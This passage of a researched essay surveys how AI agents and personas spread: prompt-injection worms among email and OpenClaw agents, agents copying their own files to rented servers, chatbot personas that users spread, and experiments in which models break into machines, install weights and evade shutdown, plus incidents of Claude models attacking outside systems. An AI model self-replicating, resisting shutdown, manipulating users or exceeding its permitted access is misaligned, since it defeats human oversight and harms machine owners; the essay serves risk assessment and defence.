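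AI's rapid spread does not refute this objection. Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch AI comparison in which the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, about four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. The AI figures cover only one kind of test question and begin in 2023. Even if they hold more widely, a technology can become cheap quickly and still depend on people for every new installation.

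Unlike the electric motor, AI does a growing share of the work of its own spread. Electric motors powered factories, but they did not design generators, repair the network or advise customers to buy electricity. AI systems now do similar design, repair and advisory work. To bring an AI system into a new business, someone has to see a use for it, choose a product, write and test the software that connects it, approve the result and pay. AI can do much of the writing and testing, and it influences the choice of product when a customer asks it for advice. People still give most of the approvals and pay the bills.

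The reply therefore holds well for programming, partly for choosing, and barely for approving and paying. It also depends on how much of a job AI can complete without help. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 16.1 percent of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test began.

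At present, both the objection and the reply are correct. Commercial growth would stop if people stopped wanting AI, and it would be slower without AI's own work. "Self-propagation" describes AI's contribution literally and the rest of the process only figuratively. It would literally describe the whole process if an agent could find a customer, do the work, collect the payment and rent the chips for its next copy. Qu and colleagues' level 3 agents, which start new instances faster than anyone takes them down, would come close to that.

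## Spread through prompts, agent files and human users

Commercial growth depends on companies and customers choosing to run more copies. An AI system's instructions or character can also spread without that choice, and without anyone copying weights. They can spread through text that gets agents to pass it on, through the small set of files that defines an agent, or through a person who repeats what a chatbot wrote.

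### Text that agents pass on

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and doesn't reliably tell them apart. An assistant that reads an email may therefore follow an instruction hidden in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A self-propagating prompt exploits this weakness to make the assistant copy the prompt into its next outgoing message.

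Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a test worm called Morris II, named after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Their assistant stored incoming mail and looked up relevant messages whenever it wrote a new one. If it retrieved a poisoned message, that message could make it copy the poisoned text into the outgoing email, along with private details from the victim's mailbox. In one set-up, about one in five of the assistant's emails compromised another assistant. At that rate, the number of infected assistants would grow only if each one wrote to more than five uninfected ones before someone cleaned it up. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve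 and process mail automatically. The worm never ran on a public email system.

Morris II could act only when a search retrieved the poisoned email. Many newer agents keep standing instructions in text files that they load at every start, so an instruction that gets into those files is loaded again each time. OpenClaw, an open-source harness with more than 40,000 active instances, works this way, and its agents exchange messages with people and other agents in group chats and forums.

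*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a worm could spread among OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the receiving agent saved the worm's instructions in its own files, carried out an attached task after a restart, and then passed the instructions on.

The worm, which a March 2026 version of the study called ClawWorm, succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials on five models. It succeeded least often on Kimi-K2.5, at 40 percent, and most often on MiniMax-M2.5, at 84 percent. The success rate also depended on the worm's route. For each route, the table shows the average success rate for a single infection across all five models, then the rate per hop in separate tests with the default model, MiniMax-M2.5. The last column raises the per-hop rate to the fifth power, which gives the chance of completing five hops in a row if every hop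 is equally likely to succeed.

| Route | Single infection, five models | Per hop, MiniMax-M2.5 | Five hops in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared web page | 51% | 86% | 47% |
| Shared skill file | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| Direct message | 55% | 74% | 22% |

A web page or skill file stays the same however many agents read it, but each model that passes on a direct message rewrites it, and the text becomes vaguer and less commanding with successive rewrites. Later hops are therefore more likely to fail than early ones, and the 22 percent figure is probably too high.

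The most reliable routes are also the easiest to cut off centrally. Someone can take down a web page, and the operators of OpenClaw's skill marketplace can remove a malicious skill. Direct messages have no central point where they can be blocked, but they become less effective over time.

A worm can keep spreading when one chain of infection breaks, because each infected agent can reach several others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues project how a worm would spread among 40,000 agents if each one met five others per round. With MiniMax-M2.5, each infected agent would at first infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round. Even with Kimi-K2.5, it would infect two. If owners cleaned up 5 percent of infected agents per round, the infected share of the population would settle at 95 percent or more. If they cleaned up half, it would still settle between 37 and 58 percent.

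This projection depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per round. With one contact per round and half the infected agents cleaned up, the worm dies out. It also treats every agent as equally exposed. In practice, messages from people would crowd the channels, some owners would notice odd requests, and others would have changed the default settings, so Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect real spread to be slower.

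The study's tests of defences are more useful than its projection. Written warnings in the agent's files, even very specific ones, only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Blocking the agent from running commands stopped the task attached to the worm, but the worm still spread to other agents in 70 percent of trials, so an agent could carry it without visible harm. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards file changes when the session ends, stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, but none of the 82 public configuration files the study could read had it switched on. Only 14 of the files the study collected came from active deployments, so the sample is small.

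Other harnesses have the same weakness. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57 percent of trials on Hermes Agent, an independently developed harness. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies worms that spread across platforms, again in controlled research environments.

These worms are all self-propagating prompts, so each owner can clean only their own agent. But a harness's developers can protect most users at once by turning the sandbox on by default.

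### The files that define an agent

An agent can also use its files to start a new agent. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by eggsyntax, argues that this is likely to become a problem before models can steal their own weights. The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another take up about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. The harness is free to download, so the agent doesn't have to copy it.

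In the post's example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent the server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the second agent. eggsyntax considers every step well within the abilities of current models. The example is harmless because Alice asked for the copy and can delete it. The copy becomes a concern if nobody is watching it, or if it can keep itself running on free hosting or with money from odd jobs, donations or scams.

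The copy still needs a model to call, and in early 2026 only a few companies' models could keep an agent going on long tasks. Those companies can refuse to serve the copy, the hosting company can shut down its server, and banks can block its payments. eggsyntax expects shutdown to range from simple to very difficult, and to be hardest for an agent that runs on an open-weight model and on computers without a central operator. eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilisation.

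Several readers doubted that such agents would get far. One, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found it expensive and passive, constantly asking for permission, and thought its underlying model would refuse to spread itself even if told to. The reader expected this to change once open-weight models matched the closed models of March 2026, which they thought would take six to nine months. eggsyntax mostly agreed. That period is now ending, and open-weight models have improved, so passivity and refusals offer less protection than before.

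Another reader had never seen a model decide, unprompted, to buy itself a web address. When a third reader asked whether the post meant spontaneous copying or copying on human orders, eggsyntax replied that the difference mostly doesn't matter. A line of agents might begin with a deliberate order, a careless prompt, or an ordinary prompt with an unlikely result. This reply is convincing about how much harm such agents could do once they are loose, but less so about how likely they are to get loose. Still, one person releasing them on purpose would be enough, and the post mentions a developer who wants to.

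There was also disagreement about whether anyone would notice, and neither side had a test to support its view. One reader argued that cryptocurrency payments are traceable and that a large population of agents would leave a trail of calls to model providers. eggsyntax answered that providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day and that successful agents would blend in.

In the thread, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, not counting scams that people start. One reader gave even odds that such agents would appear by the end of the year. eggsyntax later added that RepliBench, the AISI test suite, had a year earlier considered agents that copy everything except the model.

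Alice's second agent can do whatever the first can, and it keeps running if the first one stops, so creating it comes close to self-replication. But the model's weights stay with the provider, which can stop both agents by closing one account. Self-propagation is the safer label until the agent can bring a model with it or download one.

#### What Moltbook showed

In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network meant for OpenClaw agents, attracted intense attention, partly because some posts read as if the agents were organising themselves. The episode showed that many people will give an agent broad access to their computer and then connect it to a forum full of text from strangers, which is the kind of channel a self-propagating prompt needs.

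Moltbook did not show that agents had begun to spread on their own initiative. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it was hard to tell whether people had faked a post, heavily prompted an agent to write it, or left the agent to itself. One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* cited reports that a large share of the accounts were fake. A related project, Moltbunker, advertised a network where agents could copy themselves without a central gatekeeper, but eggsyntax thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a reader who looked into it found no working demonstration. By March, Moltbook had lost nearly all its momentum, while use of OpenClaw kept growing.

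Doubts about who wrote the posts matter a great deal for claims about what agents want, but less for the risk of spread, because a message can spread equally well whether or not its author was sincere.

### People as carriers

A chatbot with no tools can't copy a file, but it can write something that a user wants to share. The main report on this is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From early April 2025, many users reported that they had "awakened" a persona, a consistent character that the model plays. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model offered in ChatGPT.

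Over the following weeks, the users posted long texts their personas had written, often about spirals, recursion and the self-awareness of AI. Some founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. They also shared two kinds of text that helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a prompt that gets another person's chatbot to adopt a similar persona. A "spore" is a record of one persona that lets a user restore it in a new conversation or move it to another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

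Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, and also leads to more such personas. She thinks most of the personas she found fit this description, though some seemed harmless or even helpful. She considers it most likely that the models arrived by accident at a style of conversation that led some users to spread it.

The evidence for this is thin. One person searched public posts for a pattern, and nobody knows how many cases there were or how the people involved compare with other heavy chatbot users. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether such people are more susceptible or just more likely to post about it. She also found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot or the user first suggested spreading the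 persona.

It is also unclear how much the seeds copied. A commenter compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion carries hardly any information, because the other protein could already misfold that way. If GPT-4o had a built-in tendency toward spiral talk, a seed may only have triggered it. Lopez's observations support this to some extent, since the same themes seem to have come up independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights". If personas were similar without any contact, copying explains less of the similarity.

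Another commenter objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people who believe a chatbot is a suffering mind have an understandable reason to help it, and that an account of how the texts spread has to include that belief. Lopez replied that good motives don't stop a relationship from being parasitic, and that the chatbots also fed users' sense of their own importance. The commenter seems right that the belief helps explain the spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay by Raymond Douglas, treats the pattern of text as what spreads and the persona as a symptom of it. On this view, a persona can be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it does harm.

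#### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Lopez reports that many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and that a campaign brought the model back within days. According to *Persona Self-replication Experiment*, an April 2026 post, the wave of personas ended after OpenAI trained its models not to support them, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface despite protests.

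The campaign shows that users' attachment to a model can keep it running longer than its owner intended, though this is persistence rather than spread. The campaign is poor evidence that the model was trying to survive, because people who only preferred its style also had a reason to complain. Lopez wonders whether the tactic was more than luck, but she has no evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign.

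The seeds count as self-propagation if a chatbot wrote them and persuaded a user to post them. The case is less clear if the user went looking for such a persona and wanted to show it off, and it is rarely possible to tell from the public record which happened.

OpenAI could end the wave because it controlled the weights and the hardware, and was willing to train against the personas. *Persona Self-replication Experiment* adds that other developers did not offer the personas a refuge. The seeds are still online, and OpenAI can't remove a persona from an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

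### Traits that pass through training data

Many of the personas' manifestos had the stated aim of getting into the training data of later models. Lopez doesn't show that any succeeded, but experiments show that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls. The lists never mentioned owls, so removing suspicious words from the data would not prevent the effect. The trait generally did not transfer when the two models came from different base models, so the finding matters most to developers who train new models on the output of their existing ones.

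*Persona Self-replication Experiment* tested a deliberate version. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained a copy of GPT-4o to support it. Playing the persona, that model listed what a successor should keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the list into a plan and played the user in 50 new conversations with the model. The experimenters then trained an ordinary GPT-4o on those conversations alone.

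They then asked the new model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2. It rated the persona 1.38 points above the average of the other six, while the ordinary GPT-4o had rated it 1.08 points below. The same training had much less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, raising the persona's lead from 0.25 to 0.42.

A second test found the two models hard to tell apart, but the persona's prompt seems to account for much of the likeness. The original model had to pick its own answer from a pair. When both models had the prompt, it was right in 58 percent of 50 attempts, which is close to guessing. It was right even less often against an ordinary GPT-4o that had the prompt but no extra training. When the new model did not have the prompt, the original was right 98 percent of the time.

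This is self-propagation with a lot of help, since the persona only specified what to preserve, and people and a second model did the rest. A company that sells training on its closed models can refuse such a job, but anyone with enough hardware can do the same training on an open-weight model.

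## Models that copy themselves onto other machines

In the cases covered so far, either people did the copying or the model's weights stayed where they were. An agent that can copy its own weights to another computer and run them there can spread without a willing person or an account with a provider. In December 2024, researchers could only show models copying themselves on machines the models already controlled. By June 2026, another team had run an AI worm that spread through a test network for a week at a time.

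To make a copy on a new machine, an agent has to get through four stages:

- find a suitable host;
- gain access to it;
- install the model there and get it running;
- have the new copy continue from there.

A failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the probabilities of passing each stage multiply. An agent that passes each stage 80 percent of the time completes all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8^4 = 0.41). But it can usually try again, and with three independent attempts its chance of making at least one copy rises to about 79 percent. A model can therefore do much better in a test that runs for days than in one that scores single attempts. Speed also matters, because the rate b in the growth equation is the number of attempts each copy makes per day times the share that succeed.

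All the main studies either complete at least one of these stages for the agent or make it much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. They also all tell the agent to copy itself or set it up to do so. They therefore measure whether an agent can copy itself rather than how likely it is to do so on its own.

### Copying on a machine the model already controls

The first widely reported experiment came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. It used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Llama model made a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials and the Qwen model in nine of ten. Ten trials each are too few to rank the models, since a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in seven.

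The researchers gave each model a harness with tools for operating the computer and told it to replicate. In one scenario, the model had to notice that it was about to be shut down and copy itself first. In the other, it had to copy itself and set the copy to do the same, which also tests the fourth stage. A model usually began by exploring the system to work out which files it consisted of and how they ran, then wrote a plan and carried it out. When it met problems that would have stopped a simple copying script, such as missing files or conflicting programs, it sometimes ended the conflicting programs, restarted the machine or searched the system for clues.

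BGR's *AI can now replicate itself, a 'red line'* objected that the models had only done as they were told. That is a fair reply to anyone who saw the result as rebellion, but the experiment can still show what the models were able to do. The experiment's more serious limitation is that the agents were already inside a machine with suitable chips, working software and the necessary permissions. They didn't have to complete the first two stages, and the third was easier than it would be on an unfamiliar computer because everything the model needed was already running.

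In the larger study by Pan and colleagues in March 2025, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, but the study has the same limitation. Together, the two studies show that some open-weight models could install and start copies of themselves without help in familiar environments.

### RepliBench and the separate skills

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, in which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke replication into 86 separate tasks instead of asking for a complete copy. Where they could, they used simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

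Black and colleagues tested five leading models. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the tasks it requires and were improving rapidly.

This seems to contradict the Fudan result, since two weaker models had copied themselves four months earlier. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A model that copies itself where it already runs has a working example of the environment it must build, but on a new machine it has to rebuild that environment from scratch.

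UK AISI wanted RepliBench to support arguments that a model is safe because it can't replicate itself. If a model can't do the component tasks, it probably can't replicate either. But a poor harness could make a capable model fail those tasks, and a 2026 study suggests that this happened with small models.

### Breaking in and installing a model

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, added the second stage. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a target computer, install a working model there and give it a copy of the harness and prompt. Each target had one of four kinds of security weakness.

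| Agent's model | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |

The third row matters more for population growth than the 81 percent that news reports led with. Claude leaves behind a Qwen model, so the next break-in depends on that model's skill. If Claude installs Qwen3.5-122B and each agent tries once, the chance of two successful copies in a row is at most 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15 percent. The chance of three in a row is at most 3 percent. Qwen3.6-27B starts with a much lower success rate, but each copy has the same ability as the original, so its chance of three in a row is slightly higher, at 3.6 percent. It also runs on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU.

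Air and colleagues showed that such a chain can happen. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to the news site The Slop. The researchers stopped it after three stages, while the last copy was still running. Another news site, TokenFeed, reports that each stage took about 50 minutes, or about two and a half hours in all. The chain shows that a copy can repeat what its parent did, but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen. If each attempt succeeded about one time in three, only about one in 28 series of three attempts would succeed throughout.

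Even that rate would be alarming if suitable targets never ran out, because an agent that tried every 50 minutes and succeeded a third of the time would produce a new copy every two and a half hours. But the experiment supplied suitable targets. The website Live in the Future points out that a competent administrator would have repaired the weaknesses, that every target had a GPU that could run the model, and that the harness approved the agent's commands without human review. A rogue agent would have to find machines that were both badly protected and powerful enough to run the model.

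Experts cited in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* disagree about the implications. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thought this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server and copied itself there. But he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the model to do worse against a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new host would reveal the intrusion.

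O'Reilly's point about monitoring is convincing for an ordinary office network but weaker for servers already used for AI, where large downloads of model files are routine. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model is 54 GB, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about seven minutes. A copy could also download the weights from a public site, so no large file would pass between the two victims.

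### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Air and colleagues chose the targets that their agents attacked. A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto released an agent on a whole network and let it run for a week without intervening. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 such runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and "internet of things" (IoT) devices, everyday objects with a network connection. Each machine had weaknesses of a kind common in company networks.

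The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the weights there. On a machine without one, it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a GPU machine the worm already controlled. The worm never needed a company's API, and after the start it ran entirely on its victims' machines.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 percent). Guan and colleagues give the first share as 73.8 percent of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled. RepliBench's models had struggled to replicate onto new computers a year earlier, but this worm had more trouble gaining control of machines than copying itself to them.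 It failed to gain control of about ten machines per run, and of those it did control, it failed to copy itself to fewer than three.

The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. Growing from one machine to about 21 in seven days takes 4.4 doublings, or roughly one every 1.6 days. If growth slowed as the network filled up, the early doublings were faster.

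Not all of the 20.4 machines hold a full copy of the worm. A machine with the weights and the harness could carry on alone, but a camera with only the harness would stop functioning as part of the worm if it lost contact with every GPU machine. Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point whose removal would halt it, but this is true only once it has taken over more than one machine with a GPU. A defender who found the GPU machines could stop the rest by cleaning far fewer than 20 machines.

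A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once people patch the weaknesses it exploits. This one worked out an attack for each machine it encountered and changed its approach if the first attempt failed. It also read public security notices during the run and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused enormous damage through a weakness that had had a patch available for months. A worm that can act on a notice within days would leave owners much less time to patch their machines.

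#### Why a small model was enough

Earlier tests had suggested that models of this size were too weak for such work. The models lost track of passwords they had found, repeated failed attacks and wrote faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that the models mainly lacked knowledge. A small model might correctly infer that a server has a certain weakness but not recall the exact form an attack has to take. Their harness supplied such facts when the model needed them, recorded discoveries and divided the work into phases. They argue that with this help, a model on one GPU reasons well enough to spread through a network.

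If Guan and colleagues are right, a finding that a model cannot replicate holds only for the harness the testers used. They cite RepliBench as one of the studies that dismissed small models. But their explanation also means that people built much of the worm's competence into the harness. Guan and colleagues have withheld its details to avoid helping criminals, and only vetted researchers will be able to request access, so it may be some time before anyone else can measure how much the harness contributed.

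The researchers made it easier for the worm to spread by putting weaknesses on every machine. But they gave it no way to hide or cover its tracks, which a criminal would try to add.

### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

The Palisade chain and the Toronto worm both needed machines with GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether a replicator could do without such machines. Zhou and Freeman looked at IoT devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes, which plug into a television to play video. They concentrated on getting a model to run on hardware that nobody had prepared for it. They mostly left out the break-in, because earlier work had shown that small models could manage it (IT-Administrator, *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*).

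The study contains several separate experiments. Many of the claims about it go wrong by treating them as one.

#### A model spread over 15 television boxes

The researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about 55 dollars each, none with more than 4 GB of memory. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, takes up about 13 GB even at four bits per parameter, so it could not fit on one box. The researchers put two of its layers on each box. To produce a token, each box runs its two layers and passes the result to the next box, until all the layers have run.

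Together the 15 boxes held one copy of the model and produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a page of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the study. The experiment therefore shows only that such devices can run a fairly capable model.

#### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

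In the second experiment, an agent installed the software for running a model. This software has to match the chip, the operating system and the versions of many other programs, so a script that works on one computer often fails on the next. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters), had to get a model server working on nine types of hardware, including Macs, a PC with a gaming GPU, Google's own AI chips and the Jetson Nano, a small circuit board. It succeeded on eight. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself.

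The researchers also tested whether agents could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. When one instance failed or got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the earlier instances' notes, error messages and attempted solutions. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded about 45 percent of the time without these records. With them, its success rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent over six generations.

The weights did not change during this improvement. The notes resemble von Neumann's device F, except that their changes came from lessons the agents had learned rather than from accidents. A few pages of text are also far easier to send than a new set of weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave no measurable benefit, because the small model often failed to ask useful questions. If that holds more generally, cutting a small replicator off from the leading companies' models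 would not slow it down much.

#### Spreading through eight nodes

The third experiment tested the whole sequence. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started a worm on the network. It had to find the other machines, move to them, install a model and carry on from there. The machines had an entry point that required no login, so breaking in took almost no skill.

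GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight nodes in four of five runs and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*, Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world, and they did not test how human defenders would respond.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, was too large to run on the nodes. It ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each node. This is again self-propagation rather than self-replication. The worm also had an off switch, because shutting down the GLM-5.2 server would have stopped the agent.

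The study's trivial break-in is more realistic than it sounds. The 2016 botnet Mirai spread by trying manufacturers' default passwords. Another botnet, Kimwolf, has infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap TV boxes like those the study emulated. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, notes that some of these boxes leave the factory without basic protection. Access may well be the easiest stage for this class of device, though real boxes vary more than the study's eight identical emulators.

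#### The year-end projection

*Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that no model was yet both small enough to fit on the devices and capable of completing the sequence.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon after. The estimate assumes that a small model with the same general score as GLM-5.2 would be equally good at copying itself, although only one open-weight model has passed the test so far. The test is also a simplified exercise.

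Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that tests models for AI labs and governments. He told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that he would have started to worry slightly later, in about the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he did.

On better hardware, small models have already gone further than the projection implies. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, broke into servers and copied its own weights in Palisade's tests in May. The Toronto worm also ran on a small model. Both had GPUs, on which the usual software for running models works well, and the Toronto team had built an elaborate harness. Anthropic's date is best read as an estimate for cheap, unfamiliar devices, because small models can already copy themselves onto badly protected GPU servers.

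#### A fleet of two million boxes

Even a capable model would copy itself slowly on such devices. At the speed measured on the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to install a model. Gemma4-26B-A4B would take 71 to 150 hours, which implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per installation. A conventional worm can start running on a new machine within seconds.

Zhou and Freeman also estimate how much a network the size of Kimwolf could produce. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, Kimwolf's two million devices would run about 133,000 copies. News reports put their combined output at about 80,000 tokens a second, roughly as much as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because it requires 0.6 tokens a second from each copy and the boxes produced 0.39. At the measured speed, the copies would produce about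 52,000 tokens a second in total, equivalent to 26 chips by the same conversion.

Either number is tiny, about enough chips to hold a single trillion-parameter model. Spreading to TV boxes would be a poor way for a replicator to gather computing power, and 133,000 copies that each write a page every 21 minutes could not do much demanding work. They could still do what existing botnets do, such as flooding a website with traffic, which requires internet connections more than computing power.

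The copies would work at the same time, so spreading would take far less than the 6,300 years of agent work that Tom's Hardware cites to argue that the scenario is too slow to be impressive. That total comes from two million installations at 28 hours each. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which is 51 days if the number doubles every three days and about four months if it doubles every week. These estimates assume that nobody removes any copies and that new devices remain easy to find, and neither is likely to hold for that long. Each installation would send several gigabytes of files to a device that normally only receives video, and a model divided among 15 boxes produces constant traffic between them, which internet providers could detect.

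A criminal or a rogue agent would have little reason to use the design in its pure form. Tom's Hardware describes a more practical hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. Most infected devices would then not need to store the model's weights.

#### Michael Bailey's objections

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai that Anthropic cites. He told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he disputes how new they are and whether "self-replicating" is the right word.

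He points out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, from routers to cameras, but people had to prepare a version for each type of chip. AI could automate that work. He doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way", because the network was emulated and the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack. This is a reasonable judgement of Anthropic's experiment alone, but the Toronto study is better evidence of adaptation because its worm had to find different ways into different machines. A change in the economics could also be serious in itself. If attackers no longer need skilled people to prepare each version, many more devices become worth attacking.

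Bailey's second objection is that dividing a model among many devices is not full propagation, since a traditional worm puts an exact copy of itself on each machine. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The objection correctly describes the experiment with GLM-5.2, but it is less persuasive as a point of definition. If a group of 15 boxes set up another group of 15 that ran independently, there would be two copies of the model, just as there would be with two GPU clusters.

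He also says that some worms change their behaviour to avoid detection, but that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. That seems too strong, because agents already behave differently when their notes or instructions change, as Anthropic's experiment with inherited notes showed. The Toronto worm also wrote new attacks without retraining.

Engadget suggests the warning may have been partly marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thinks the company is more likely worried about reckless competitors. Readers can judge the measurements without knowing the company's motive. Bailey's practical advice, the same as it was for Mirai, is to repair known weaknesses, isolate devices and stop using default passwords.

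### What has worked from end to end

The table compares what the agents in each study had to do for themselves.

| Study | Find a host | Gain access | Install and run | Continue from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Given | Given | Own weights, in familiar surroundings | Yes, in one scenario |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Given | Broke into deliberately weak targets | Own weights, or Qwen's for closed models | Three hops |
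| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Searched a closed network | Broke into deliberately weak machines | Own weights on GPU machines, harness alone elsewhere | Five generations on average |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Searched a closed network | No login required | A smaller model's weights | Up to eight nodes, run from one server |

The Toronto worm comes closest to the full sequence. It found hosts, broke in, installed its own model on machines that could run it, and kept spreading for several generations without help. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B did nearly as much over the internet, between four countries. So by mid-2026, open-weight models that fit on a single GPU could replicate themselves in the full sense, given enough weakly protected machines with suitable hardware.

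No one knows yet how often agents would find such machines outside a test. None of these experiments tested a replicating agent against a security team trying to remove it. No small model has copied its own weights from one consumer device to another. The experiments lasted a week at most and ran on networks that researchers provided, so they don't show whether a population of copies could survive for months while owners repair, replace and switch off their machines.

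However, AI agents have broken into real systems during tests that went wrong. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models attacked outside companies or services because a misconfigured exercise had left them connected to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The package ran on strangers' machines, but it was not a copy of the model. Each incident involved a single instance that kept to its assigned exercise, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. These cases suggest that the strongest closed models can find and enter poorly protected real systems, though they don't have their own weights to copy.

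None of the studies, or the news reports about them up to October 2026, describes a model that replicated itself outside a test. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of no malware in the wild that had carried a language model. In October, Anthropic stressed that its experiments had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence against a large outbreak, which would have produced a lot of traffic, but much weaker evidence against a small one, since millions of people own hijacked TV boxes without knowing it.

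## Why a system would spread: orders, goals and selection

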